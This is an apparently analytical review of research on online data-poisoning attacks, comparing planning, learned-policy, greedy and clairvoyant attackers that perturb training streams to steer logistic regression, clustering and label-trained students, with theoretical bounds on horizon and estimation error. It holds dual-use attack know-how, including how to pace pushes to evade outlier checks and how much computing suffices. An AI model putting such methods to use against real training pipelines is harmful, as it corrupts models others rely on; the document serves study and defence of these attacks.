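Because DDPG uses neural networks in both roles, it is not guaranteed to converge. When Lillicrap and colleagues tested it on a driving game, some training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap and others produced nothing sensible. They averaged their results over five runs. The poisoning study shows a single curve for the learned policy on each stream, so it is hard to know how often an attacker would have to retrain to get a good policy.

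### Two centres on a line

In the first test, clean items are single numbers, half of them scattered around $-1$ and half around $+1$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The victim keeps two cluster centres, which start at $-2$ and $+2$ and would drift inwards to about $-1$ and $+1$ without an attack. The attacker wants them at $-3$ and $+3$, so the clean data tends to pull them away from the attacker's targets. The settings are the same as for the running average above, and the attack lasts $T = 500$ steps. All five attackers faced the same stream.

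| Attack | Total discounted cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3372 | 11% |
| Planner | 1265 | 99.6% |
| Learned policy | 1267 | 99.5% |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 | 100% |

The two-point difference between the planner and the learned policy on a single stream isn't evidence that either is better. The gap between both of them and the greedy attack is much too large to be chance.

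The formulas for the running average provide a check on these totals. Each centre takes in about every second item, so it behaves like a running average that updates half as often, with a natural level of 1 and a target of 3. With this simplification, the formulas give totals of about 3,620 for doing nothing, 3,370 for the greedy attack and 1,260 for the best possible plan. The match is partly luck, since the test used one random stream and the running average is a rough model of soft k-means. Still, it suggests that the victim's nonlinearity hardly mattered here and that the test mainly confirms what a linear calculation would predict.

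The same calculation explains the shape of the cost curves. The greedy attacker moves each item by 0.1 to 0.2, which barely affects the victim. The best plan begins by moving items by about 3.9 and ends up moving them by about 1.7, with the centres settled near $\pm 2.7$. Its first step costs about 34, compared with 20 for doing nothing. A step under attack costs less than a step without one only after about 17 steps, and the attacker's total cost is lower only after about 40. Zhang and colleagues report this higher early cost for both the planner and the learned policy.

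If the model updates nightly, 40 steps means almost six weeks of losses before the attack breaks even. The attack is also easiest to detect during this period. A typical item from the right-hand cluster, moved outwards by 3.9, lands near 4.9, and only about one clean item in 20,000 lies that far from zero. The victims in this study learn from whatever they receive. A victim that rejected outliers, like the intrusion detectors of Kloft and Laskov, would have blocked the early steps on which the plan depends.

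The clairvoyant attack weakens near the end of the stream. A clairvoyant attacker knows when the evaluation ends as well as what the items are, and a late push has little time to affect the result. With 20 steps left, a push has only about a quarter of its usual long-run value, and at the last step the best push is as weak as the greedy one. The centres start to drift back, but most of the effect of that drift would come after step $T$, when the evaluation has ended. The planner and the learned policy don't take $T$ into account, so they keep pushing.

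That gives the clairvoyant attack an advantage unrelated to foreseeing the data. The advantage is negligible in the 500-step test, because discounting leaves the last hundred steps with about 1% of the total weight. In the other tests, $T$ is 300 and the last hundred steps carry about 9%, so this advantage may account for part of any small gap to the clairvoyant attack.

The 2020 text gives the planner's horizon in this test as 100, but the legend of the cost plot gives it as 80. In the simplified calculation, a planner with $h = 100$ would finish about 2 points above the best plan and one with $h = 80$ about 6 points above, so the conclusion holds either way. The discrepancy would matter to someone trying to reproduce the result exactly.

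### Ten streams from real data

Zhang and colleagues then turned ten datasets into streams, five for each victim, by drawing rows at random with replacement. They reduced any dataset with more than 30 features to 30 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1. For each stream, they drew the victim's starting model and the attacker's target at random. The attacks lasted 300 steps, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ as before, and with $\lambda = 100$ for logistic regression and $\lambda = 10$ for clustering.

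| Victim | Data | Features | Planner's horizon | Best attack without foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Banknotes | 4 | 80 | Planner |
| Logistic regression | Breast cancer | 9 | 80 | Planner |
| Logistic regression | Cardiotocography | 25 | 20 | Learned policy |
| Logistic regression | Sonar | 60, cut to 30 | 20 | Learned policy |
| Logistic regression | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784, cut to 30 | 20 | Learned policy |
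| Clustering, 2 centres | User knowledge | 6 | 80 | Planner |
| Clustering, 2 centres | Breast cancer | 10 | 80 | Planner |
| Clustering, 3 centres | Seeds | 8 | 80 | Planner |
| Clustering, 5 centres | Posture | 11 | 80 | Planner |
| Clustering, 2 centres | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784, cut to 30 | 80 | Planner |

On the seven streams where the planner planned 80 steps ahead, it matched the clairvoyant attack. The learned policy was close behind on most streams and beat the planner on the three where the planner planned only 20 steps ahead. On all ten streams, the greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack.

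The table doesn't isolate the effect of a short horizon, because no stream has results for both horizons. All three streams with $h = 20$ are also logistic regression with at least 25 features. A planner with $h = 80$ might have won on those three as well, or the learned policy might be better on larger logistic regression problems. Testing several values of $h$ on a single stream would have distinguished these explanations.

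There is still good reason to suspect the horizon, because this version of logistic regression has no built-in forgetting, so a change to the weights can last until other items undo it. If the change were permanent, a 20-step plan would capture only 18% of its discounted benefit, and an 80-step plan 55%. In the running-average example, much of the loss from a short horizon also disappears once the attacker assigns a value to the model at the end of the plan. Zhang and colleagues gave their planner no such value, but the learned policy has one built in, because its critic estimates the cost of everything that follows. An attacker could combine the two by planning 20 steps and using the critic to value the model at the end, though the study doesn't try this.

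Attack results varied widely between streams. For logistic regression, the lowest possible total cost is about $-9{,}500$, which would require perfect alignment with the target from the first step without changing any items. The cost axis runs down to $-8{,}000$ for the banknotes but only to $-4{,}000$ for the handwritten digits and $-2{,}000$ for cardiotocography. Chance plays a part, since some random starting models lie closer to their targets than others. The number of features probably matters too. A random starting model has a length of about 2 with 4 features and 5.5 with 30. To turn it by 45 degrees, the attacker has to move it sideways by its own length, and when the changes to an item are large, each unit of change moves the model by at most about 0.01. Spread over 50 steps, the turn adds roughly 800 to the total cost with 4 features and 6,000 with 30, and the latter is a large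 share of the 9,500 or so that perfect alignment could subtract. With more features, the attacker therefore has to turn the model more slowly and accept a worse result.

The clustering totals can't be compared across streams either. The attacker's cost sums squared distances over every coordinate of every centre, so the total with no attack is around 10,000 on the smallest problem and several times that on the largest.

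### Why the greedy attack failed on every stream

The logistic regression experiments probably used the updated model, $\theta_{t+1}$, as in the first version of the study, rather than $\theta_t$, as in the 2020 formula. With $\theta_t$, the greedy and no-attack curves would coincide, but the text reports a slight gain for the greedy attack on all ten streams.

With these settings the difference is small in any case. Take an item that the victim finds equally likely to belong to either class, and a model at right angles to the target, where a small turn pays most. A change to the item can push the weights towards the target directly, and it can also alter how strongly the victim responds to the item. Counting both effects, the best greedy change typically has a size of about

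$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{4\,\|\theta\|}\sqrt{1+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{4}},$$

which is roughly 0.18 with 4 features and 0.13 with 30, while the items themselves have typical lengths of 2 and 5.5. Three hundred changes of that size would turn the model by roughly ten degrees at most. So a greedy attacker who counts the right model does almost as badly as one who does nothing, and the ambiguity in the formula can't have produced the gap between the greedy attack and the other two.

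These results may not extend to greedy attacks in general. The greedy attack here gives the next model the same weight $\lambda$ as the planner does, although it counts only one step of benefit, and nobody tuned that weight. Margiotta and colleagues later found that a properly calibrated greedy attack on labels can do as well as a clairvoyant one. For the running average, a single tuned factor beat a 20-step plan. It would have been natural to try similar tuning on the three streams with $h = 20$.

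### How reliable the clairvoyant yardstick is

Most of the praise for the planner and the learned policy is for coming close to the clairvoyant attack. For logistic regression with 30 features, computing that attack means choosing 9,000 numbers at once, and a solver can get stuck at a mediocre answer. If that happens, the true optimum is lower than the reported one.

Lillicrap and colleagues met this problem in robotics. They compared DDPG with a planner that had full access to the simulated physics. On several tasks some of the learned policies scored higher than the planner, so the planner had not found the best behaviour even with perfect information. In the poisoning study no attack clearly beats the clairvoyant one, which is reassuring, and on the two-centre test the rough calculation supports its total of 1256. The real-data streams have no independent check. If the planner and the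 clairvoyant attack get stuck at similar suboptimal solutions there, they will match each other without either being close to the optimum.

### What the attacker already knew about the stream

Not knowing $P$ is supposed to be the attacker's main handicap, but it was a mild one in these experiments. The sonar stream draws with replacement from 208 rows, so the 1,000 draws the attacker saw before the attack began covered more than 99% of them, most several times. The handwritten digits are a harder test, because 1,000 draws can cover at most 8% of the about 13,000 training images of 1s and 7s. The planner still matched the clairvoyant attack on the clustering stream made from these images. This fits the finding for the running average, since a few hundred items give a good estimate of the mean. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss that a wrong estimate of $P$ can cause.

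An attacker may also be unable to get a thousand earlier items. If a shop's model learns from one batch a night, a thousand items would require almost three years of records.

Every item was drawn independently from a fixed dataset, so the streams' distribution never changed. This suits a policy that is trained once and never updated, and the experiments don't test how well such a policy works when customers' habits shift. The planner would probably cope better because it keeps adding to its record, but it would adapt slowly because it weights all items equally. A hundred steps after a sudden change, the 1,000 old items would still make up 91% of the estimate, and most of the sampled futures would reflect the old habits. An attacker could fix this by giving recent items more weight, but the estimate would be noisier.

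The attacker also knew the victim's update rule exactly. The planner computes gradients through $f$ over up to 80 consecutive steps, so a wrong learning rate or an unknown filter would affect every step of the plan. Reading the real model after each update corrects some of this error, but the size of that correction can't be determined from the study because every attacker in it had the true rule.

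The compression to 30 features also helped the attacker, because the rescaling that follows it gives all 30 directions the same variance, including those in which the original images hardly differ. A unit of change in a nearly constant direction is then penalized no more than a unit in the direction that separates a 1 from a 7. The set-up also doesn't require a perturbed item to correspond to an image with pixel values in the permitted range, so a real attacker who had to submit images would have had fewer options.

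### Five minutes per step

The two horizons in the table come from a limit on computing time. Zhang and colleagues chose $h$ so that all 300 rounds of planning together took no longer than training the learned policy. A 2019 version of the study puts this limit at 24 hours on a 12-core processor, the Intel Core i7-6800K. That leaves the planner up to

$$\frac{24 \times 3600}{300} = 288 \text{ seconds}$$

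per step, or almost five minutes.

The study used ordinary hardware. TechSpot's *Intel Core i7-6800K* page lists a desktop chip released in May 2016 for \$434. It has six cores with two threads each, so the 12 cores in the study must be threads. Anyone who could get the data and the victim's parameters could have afforded the computation.

How many steps the planner can look ahead in five minutes depends on the victim as well as the number of features. On the same compressed digits, it could plan 80 steps against clustering but only 20 against logistic regression, even though the clustering victim has twice as many parameters. Presumably the solver needs more iterations for logistic regression because that problem involves exponentials and cosines, while clustering is nearly a running average. An attacker could save some time by shifting the previous plan forward one step and using it as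 the next starting guess. The paper doesn't say whether the experiments did this.

Giving both methods the same total time is a fair way to compare them in a laboratory, but a real attacker is limited by the time between two updates. If the model updates nightly, the planner has 24 hours for each step, about 300 times the five minutes that the experiments allowed. The attacker could then plan much further than 20 steps on all three streams where the planner lost, and would have little reason to prefer the learned policy. Cursor's coding agent, which gets a new version as often as every five hours, would leave at least 60 times as long as the experiments did. If updates come every second, only the learned policy is fast enough, because a trained network answers almost instantly.

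Planning takes the same amount of computation at every step, so an attack of 3,000 steps takes ten times as much as one of 300. The learned policy takes a day to train however long the attack is, as long as it stays good enough to use. However, it can't be used until training has finished, while the planner can start on the first night.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the planner for problems of moderate size where the victim updates rarely, about once a day, and the learned policy for large problems with frequent updates that leave no time to plan or retrain. The experiments support the first recommendation well, at least for an attacker who knows the update rule. The second is partly an extrapolation. The learned policy won on the three streams where the planner ran short of time, but the victims there had only 25 or 30 parameters. The policy's input grows with every parameter of the victim,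 and on a larger victim, both training and repeating a failed run take longer.

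## How much a short horizon and a wrong model of the stream can cost

An attacker who has recorded some past items can only estimate the distribution $P$ of the next ones, and a planner with limited computing time can look only $h$ steps ahead. Theoretical results give upper bounds on how much the estimation error and the short horizon each add to the attacker's total cost. The most general bounds are far too loose to explain the experiments. Bounds for linear victims come much closer to explaining them, but require conditions that most victims don't meet.

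### A bound proportional to the error in the estimate

Zhang and colleagues measure the attacker's error by the L1 distance between the estimated and the true distribution,

$$\varepsilon = \|\hat P - P\|_1 = \sum_z |\hat P(z) - P(z)|.$$

It is 0 if the two agree and 2 if they have no possible item in common. The proof assumes that items and model parameters stay within bounded sets and that the running cost lies between 0 and some maximum $C_{\max}$. Let $\hat\phi$ be the policy that would be optimal if $\hat P$ were correct, and $\phi^*$ the policy that is optimal for the true $P$. On the real stream, from any starting state, the attacker then loses at most

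$$V^{\hat\phi} - V^{\phi^*} \le \frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof adapts the simulation lemma, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. Take any fixed policy and run it from the same state on the real stream, with total cost $V$, and on the imagined stream, with total cost $\hat V$. The current step costs the same in both cases and leads to the same next model $\theta'$, because the victim's update doesn't depend on $P$. Only the next clean item $z'$ can differ, so

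$$\hat V - V = \gamma\sum_{z'}\big(\hat P(z')-P(z')\big)\hat V(\theta',z') + \gamma\sum_{z'}P(z')\big(\hat V(\theta',z')-V(\theta',z')\big).$$

In the first sum, $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Both distributions add up to 1, so subtracting the midpoint of that range from $\hat V$ leaves the sum unchanged, and the sum is therefore at most $\varepsilon\, C_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$. The second sum is at most $\Delta$, the largest difference between $\hat V$ and $V$ over all states. Together these give

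$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\, C_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\, C_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The attacker may therefore underestimate the cost of $\hat\phi$ and overestimate the cost of $\phi^*$, each by up to $\Delta$. Since the cost of $\hat\phi$ is no higher than that of $\phi^*$ on the imagined stream, it is at most $2\Delta$ higher on the real one, which is the bound.

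To connect $\varepsilon$ with the amount of data, suppose the stream draws from $N$ distinct items and the attacker has recorded $n$ independent draws. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon \le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2^{N+1}}{\delta}}.$$

The L1 distance is the largest of $2^N$ sums, one for each way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of the $N$ differences. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded random draws is likely to stray from its mean, and it applies to each sum separately. A union bound extends the limit to all $2^N$ sums at once, which introduces the $N$ in the formula. The attacker's loss then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$.

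The conference version by Zhang and colleagues describes this as the regret from not knowing the real data sequence. But the formula compares the attacker with one who knows only $P$, so it doesn't cover the whole gap to the clairvoyant attack.

### What a thousand recorded items guarantee

An attack can lose at most $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total when every step has the maximum cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this trivial limit is $100\,C_{\max}$, while the bound is $9{,}900\,\varepsilon\,C_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01.

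An attacker would need about 19 million draws to guarantee $\varepsilon < 0.01$ with 95% confidence, but the banknote dataset has only 1,372 rows. With the 1,000 draws the attackers had, the formula guarantees only $\varepsilon \le 1.38$, which makes the bound 137 times the largest possible loss.

Hoeffding's inequality is only a small part of the problem. After 1,000 draws, about 48% of the banknote rows have not been drawn, and the actual L1 error is about 0.96. Even reducing the expected error to 0.01 would take more than 8 million draws.

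The bound is loose mainly because of the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The proof allows a single clean item to change the future cost from zero to its maximum, which can't happen in this problem. Suppose two states have the same model $\theta$ but different clean items. In either state, the attacker can send the item that would have been best in the other. The victim then makes the same update, and later clean items don't depend on the current one, so only the current perturbation cost differs. The optimal costs of the two states therefore differ by at most $C_{\max}$, rather than $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

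Only two policies matter in the last step of the proof, and each is optimal on one of the two streams. With the smaller range for both, the bound becomes

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This argument holds only if the attacker can replace any clean item with any other, as Zhang and colleagues assume. It fails if the size of each change is capped. The table shows how many draws each version needs to beat the trivial limit, at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 95% confidence.

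| Data | Distinct items | Draws needed, original bound | Draws needed, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 208 | 2.9 million | 290 |
| Banknotes | 1,372 | 19 million | 1,900 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | about 13,000 | 177 million | 18,000 |

The tighter bound still doesn't explain why attacks with 1,000 items did so well. To guarantee a loss below 5% of the trivial limit on the banknotes, the attacker would need about 750,000 draws.

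The L1 distance is part of the reason, because it treats two almost identical items as completely different. The data in the two-centre clustering test are continuous, so a finite record of them is always at distance 2 from the true distribution, however long the record is. The data also have no upper limit, so the assumption of bounded sets fails too. For continuous data, Zhang and colleagues refer to kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded item over its neighbourhood. Its L1 error shrinks roughly as $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $s$ measures how smooth the true density is. With 30 features and $s = 2$, halving the error takes about 131,000 times as much data. The planner in the clustering test sampled from the raw record and still finished within 1% of the clairvoyant attack.

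### Cutting the plan off after $h$ steps

The bound also assumes that the attacker solves the unlimited-horizon problem exactly for the estimated stream, but the planner only approximately solves an $h$-step problem.

The loss from truncation alone has a simple limit. Suppose the attacker knows $P$ and finds the best $h$-step plan at every step. Each time the attacker replans, one more step comes into view at the far end, and it adds at most $\gamma^h C_{\max}$ to what the attacker had expected to pay. Over an endless attack these additions sum to at most

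$$\gamma^h C_{\max}\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\gamma^h\, C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $\gamma^h$ is 0.82 at $h = 20$ and 0.45 at $h = 80$. So even with 80 steps of planning, this limit allows the attacker to lose up to 45% of the largest possible loss. Reducing that to 1% takes 459 steps. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023) gives a similar formula for the planning length that guarantees a chosen accuracy, which comes to about 530 steps in this case.

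This limit is loose too, since the planner with $h = 80$ matched the clairvoyant attack on seven real-data streams. The calculation assumes that everything beyond the horizon goes as badly as possible. But a replanning attacker carries out only the first action of each plan, so later events matter only if they would change that action. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a study of energy storage, defines a forecast horizon as a planning length beyond which later prices can't change the early decisions. If such a horizon exists, planning beyond it gains nothing.

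The running average has no exact forecast horizon, because each extra step of planning slightly changes the first push. But the effect of steps beyond the plan shrinks by a factor of about 0.96 per step, compared with 0.99 for the discount, so 45% of the effect remains after 20 steps and 4% after 80.

### When a shorter plan is better

A longer horizon can do harm if the planner's model is wrong, whereas so far its only drawback has been computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain this harm as overfitting in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They consider a decision problem with finite sets of states $S$ and actions $A$. The planner knows the reward for every action in every state, but has to use $n$ samples per state–action pair to estimate where each action leads.

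They shorten the horizon by planning with a smaller discount factor, which corresponds to looking about $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. If the true discount factor corresponds to $H$ steps, their bound on the loss can be written as

$$(H-h)\,R_{\max} + 2h^2 R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_h|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $|\Pi_h|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon $h$ for some set of transition probabilities. The part with $H - h$ is the loss from ignoring the distant future. The rest is the loss from planning with a model built from too little data, and it grows with $h^2$.

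The number of candidate policies also grows with the horizon. A planner that looks only one step ahead picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so there is only one candidate if there are no ties. With a long enough horizon, almost every policy is optimal for some set of transition probabilities, and a planner with little data can easily pick one that looks optimal only because of errors in its estimate of those probabilities.

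In a problem with ten states and two actions, if all 1,024 policies count as candidates, the bound is lowest at $h = 20$ with about 44,000 samples per state–action pair and at $h = 80$ with about 700,000, so a horizon four times as long requires about sixteen times the data. These sample counts are as pessimistic as the L1 bound's, but a similar pattern appeared in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99 and estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories. On average, the best discount factor for planning was far below 0.99 and rose with more data.

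They also tested a planner that builds a search tree by simulating possible futures with an accurate model. The number of simulations took the place of the amount of data. An intermediate planning depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The formula doesn't apply directly to a poisoning attacker, because the states and actions are usually continuous. More importantly, the attacker's error is of a different kind. In the experiments, the attacker knows exactly how each item changes the victim and is unsure only which clean items will arrive. Every recorded item improves its estimate of the stream for all states at once. In the running-average example, an attacker with a wrong estimate of the mean loses about 0.2%, while one who knows the mean but plans only 20 steps ahead loses 14%. Shortening the plan to guard against a wrong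 mean would make the loss much larger.

The argument is stronger if the attacker also has to learn how the victim updates. *HaM-World* (2026) tests planning with a learned simulator on four simulated control tasks, changing only the planning horizon, without retraining the simulator. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the standard horizon of 6. The paper attributes this drop to prediction errors that compound over the plan. The planner may also have had trouble searching longer plans with the same number of samples, which would lower scores even with a perfect simulator.

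*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) distinguishes the effective horizon from the optimal horizon. The effective horizon is the length beyond which more information no longer increases profit, assuming perfect forecasts. The optimal horizon is the one that works best with the uncertain forecasts the planner has. Testing an attacker on the real update rule gives little idea of the best horizon for an attacker who has only an estimate of that rule.

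*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) tightens the 2015 bound by replacing the largest conceivable loss with the actual difference in value between the best and worst states. This measure comes from *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari). The new bound also includes a factor for how strongly the choice of action affects the next state, which reduces the bound when actions have little influence.

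That factor gives a poisoning attacker no reduction. The victim's update is deterministic, so two items that produce different models always lead to different next states, and the factor takes its largest value. Small differences in value can still help, because states that differ only in the clean item are worth nearly the same. Lefebvre and Durand also find support for shorter horizons when the planner can't observe the full state. This may matter for attackers who can't read the victim's parameters, although the theory again assumes finite sets of states and actions.

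Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon by cross-validation. An attacker could split the recorded items in two, plan with one half, simulate the attack on the other, and keep the horizon with the lowest cost. In their experiments, this method came close to the best fixed horizon at every data size, though they warn that small validation sets can bias the estimate.

### Losses that grow with the square of the error

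The L1 bound grows in proportion to the error. For the running average, the loss grows with its square, which makes small errors almost harmless. If $u_t$ is the attacker's push and $u_t^*$ is the best push from the same model, the extra cost over an endless attack is exactly

$$(1+\eta^2 M)\sum_t \gamma^t\,(u_t-u_t^*)^2,$$

where $M \approx 204$ is the unlimited-horizon value from the recursion above. A wrong estimate of the mean shifts every push by an amount proportional to the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the loss therefore as $1/n$. After 1,000 recorded days the kettle seller's estimate would typically be off by about 0.3 sales a day, and the loss would be below 0.001%. This explains the success of attacks with 1,000 items much better than the L1 bound does, at least for victims that behave roughly like running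 averages.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, bound the extra cost caused by errors in the estimated dynamics, the matrices that determine the next state from the current state and action. Their controller estimates these matrices from data and plans as if the estimates were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. If the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, the horizon is unlimited and the error is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times the squared error.

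For a poisoning attacker, this corresponds to a wrong belief about how fast the victim learns. In the table, the true learning rate is 0.01, and the attacker plans with an unlimited horizon but assumes a different rate. The attacker sees the model at every step but never corrects this assumption, although a real attacker could work out this simple victim's rate from a single update. Pushes are again in units of $\theta^\dagger$.

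| Believed learning rate | First push | Steady state (share of the way to $\theta^\dagger$) | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 48% | 45% |
| 0.005 | 2.1 | 77% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 (correct) | 2.5 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 87% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 90% | 1.0% |

Overestimating the victim's learning rate tenfold hardly affects the attack. The attacker expects each push to have a large effect but also expects the victim to forget it soon, and the two errors mostly cancel. This attacker does far better than one who knows the true rate but plans only 20 steps ahead. Underestimating the rate tenfold hurts the attack, because the attacker expects most of each push's effect to come so late that discounting makes it nearly worthless.

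This doesn't follow from the theorem for realistic errors, because the theorem's constant contains the fifteenth power of a number that exceeds 200 for this victim, and the guarantee would apply only if the attacker knew the learning rate to about twenty decimal places. Mania and colleagues say they preferred a concise formula to tight constants. They also compare their result with an earlier robust controller, which allows for model errors when it plans. The robust controller's loss grows in proportion to the error, so it does worse than theirs when the error is small, but its guarantee covers larger errors.

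The theorem doesn't cover logistic regression or soft k-means, because they aren't linear. Close to a steady state, most smooth victims respond almost linearly to small changes, and losses there may well be quadratic too. This is much less certain at the start of an attack, when the pushes are largest.

The linear theory also no longer fully holds when the perturbation is capped. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows that when actions have limits, planning on the average disturbance is still optimal for a one-step horizon, but only in part of the state space for longer horizons. An attacker whose perturbations sometimes reach the cap may therefore need to plan for several possible futures.

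### Wrong predictions of individual items

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, study MPC itself, with a limited horizon and imperfect predictions. At each step they compare the planner's action with the one that a clairvoyant planner would take from the same state. They then show that if these differences stay small, the planner stays close to the clairvoyant path. With linear dynamics, the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most of order

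$$\sqrt{T\sum_{\tau=0}^{h-1}\rho^{\tau}E_\tau + \rho^{2h}T^2} \;+\; \sum_{\tau=0}^{h-1}\rho^{\tau}E_\tau.$$

Here $E_\tau$ is the sum of squared errors in all predictions made $\tau$ steps ahead, and $\rho$ is a number below 1 that depends on the system. The term with $\rho^{2h}$ is the loss from truncating the horizon. If the predictions are perfect, the loss per step shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows.

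The running average meets most of the conditions, with its clean items as the disturbances, as long as those items are bounded. However, the theorem's planner must end each plan at a preset state, while Zhang and colleagues let the planner end anywhere. A larger problem is that clean items are independent, so no amount of data lets the attacker predict the next one. Predicting the mean gives an average squared error equal to the variance of the items, and sampling a future from past items doubles that error. Either way, $E_\tau$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound, so the bound can't rule out a constant loss at every step. The true loss of this kind for the running average is below 0.02%, but the bound gives only the order of growth, so it can't show that.

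Lin and colleagues place stricter conditions on other kinds of error. If the planner's model of the dynamics is wrong, its error must stay below a certain size, because a controller with a badly wrong model may fail to keep the system stable. For nonlinear systems, the prediction errors must be small, the horizon must be long enough, and each plan must end close to the clairvoyant path, which is usually unknown.

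Neither victim in the experiments clearly meets these conditions. The theory requires a convex cost function, but the attacker's cost function for logistic regression contains a cosine, which isn't convex. Soft k-means has a suitable cost function, but errors in predicting its clean items are as large as the spread of the data, which is probably too large to count as "sufficiently small". The weights $\rho^\tau$ do help the attacker, because errors about the near future matter most. The error with the largest weight is zero, since the attacker sees the current clean item before choosing the perturbation.

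## Label attacks in which a greedy attacker nearly matches full foresight

Zhang and colleagues found the greedy attack almost useless, but they never tuned the weight it gives to the victim's next model. Margiotta and colleagues tuned this weight for an attacker that changes labels instead of inputs, which makes each decision much easier to compute. Their greedy attack came close to the clairvoyant attack on simple victims and sharply reduced the accuracy of several classifiers on real images.

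### One control for all the labels

The set-up has three models with the same architecture. The teacher represents the environment and gives every input $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, its clean label $y$. The student is the victim, and it takes one gradient step per batch to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the labels it receives. The target is the model the attacker wants the student to become, and its label for $x$ is $y^*$. The student first trains on clean labels until it matches the teacher, and then the attack begins.

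At each step the attacker chooses a single number $u$ and replaces every label in the batch with

$$y^\dagger = (1-u)\,y + u\,y^*.$$

Suppose a shop's model predicts customer ratings, and a customer gives a kettle 2 stars where the seller wants 5. With $u = 0$ the rating stays at 2, with $u = 0.5$ it becomes 3.5, and with $u = 1$ it becomes 5. Values above 1 overshoot the target, and negative values move the rating away from it. Most of the experiments on synthetic data allowed $u$ to range from $-2$ to 3. Yes-or-no labels can't be partly changed, but an attacker could flip each one with probability $u$. The student's gradient would be the same on average as with a partial change, because the gradient of the squared error is linear in the label, but it would be noisier.

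The nefarious cost is half the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the target's. The perturbation cost is $\tfrac12 C u^2$ multiplied by the average squared difference between target labels and clean labels, so $C$ has the same meaning however far apart the teacher and the target are. At $C = 1$, the perturbation cost per step of sending the target's labels unchanged equals the nefarious cost per step of leaving the student at the teacher.

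Margiotta and colleagues compare four ways to choose $u$:

- A constant attack uses the same $u$ at every step. The attacker finds the best value by simulating the student on past data.
- The weighted greedy attack uses the tuned weight on the next model. For nonlinear students, the attacker tries a grid of values for $u$, simulates one update for each and estimates the resulting nefarious cost on stored inputs.
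- The learned policy comes from TD3, a successor to the DDPG method that trains two critics and relies on the more pessimistic of their estimates.
- The clairvoyant attack again serves as the benchmark, computed with the same IPOPT solver that Zhang and colleagues used.

### Where the student settles

For a linear student, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. With very large batches, chance differences between batches vanish and the student moves in a straight line from the teacher towards the target. If $d$ is the share of that distance it has covered, one gradient step gives

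$$d_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,d_t + \kappa\,u_t, \qquad \kappa = \eta/D.$$

This is the running average from earlier, with $u$ as the push and 1 as the target. The main experiments use $\kappa = 0.02$, which gives the average a memory of about 50 steps.

In a steady state $d = u$, so the cost per step is proportional to $(1-u)^2 + C u^2$. The minimum lies at

$$d = u = \frac{1}{C+1}.$$

At $C = 1$, the formula has the student settle halfway, but it gives later costs the same weight as present ones. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, the best plan would hold the student at about 44% instead of 50%.

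Margiotta and colleagues then consider label flipping, where the label's sign gives the class and the target is the exact opposite of the teacher. A student that has covered the share $d$ has weights equal to $(1-2d)$ times the teacher's. At $d = 0.49$ its predictions are only 2% of their proper size, but every sign is right and its accuracy is 100%. At $d = 0.51$ every sign is wrong. The accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 0 as soon as $C$ falls below 1. (The formula printed in the paper has this the wrong way round, with full accuracy for $C$ below 1, but the derivation and the plots put the collapse where changing labels is cheap.)

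The student changes gradually, and its squared error on trusted labels would rise from the first steps of the attack. A shop that tracked only accuracy would notice nothing until accuracy collapsed.

### Why small batches help the attacker

With finite batches, some inputs matter more than others. Let $s$ be the part of an input that lies along the line from teacher to target, scaled to have variance 1. The clean and target labels differ in proportion to $s$, and the input also moves the student along the line in proportion to $s$. Together these effects make the push proportional to $s^2$. If $m$ is the average of $s^2$ over the batch, the student's average movement is

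$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \kappa\, m_t\,(u_t - d_t).$$

The best weight on the next model is $1/\kappa = D/\eta$, the length of the student's memory, as in the running-average example. With this weight and a small step size, the greedy choice is

$$u_t \approx \frac{m_t\,(1-d_t)}{C}.$$

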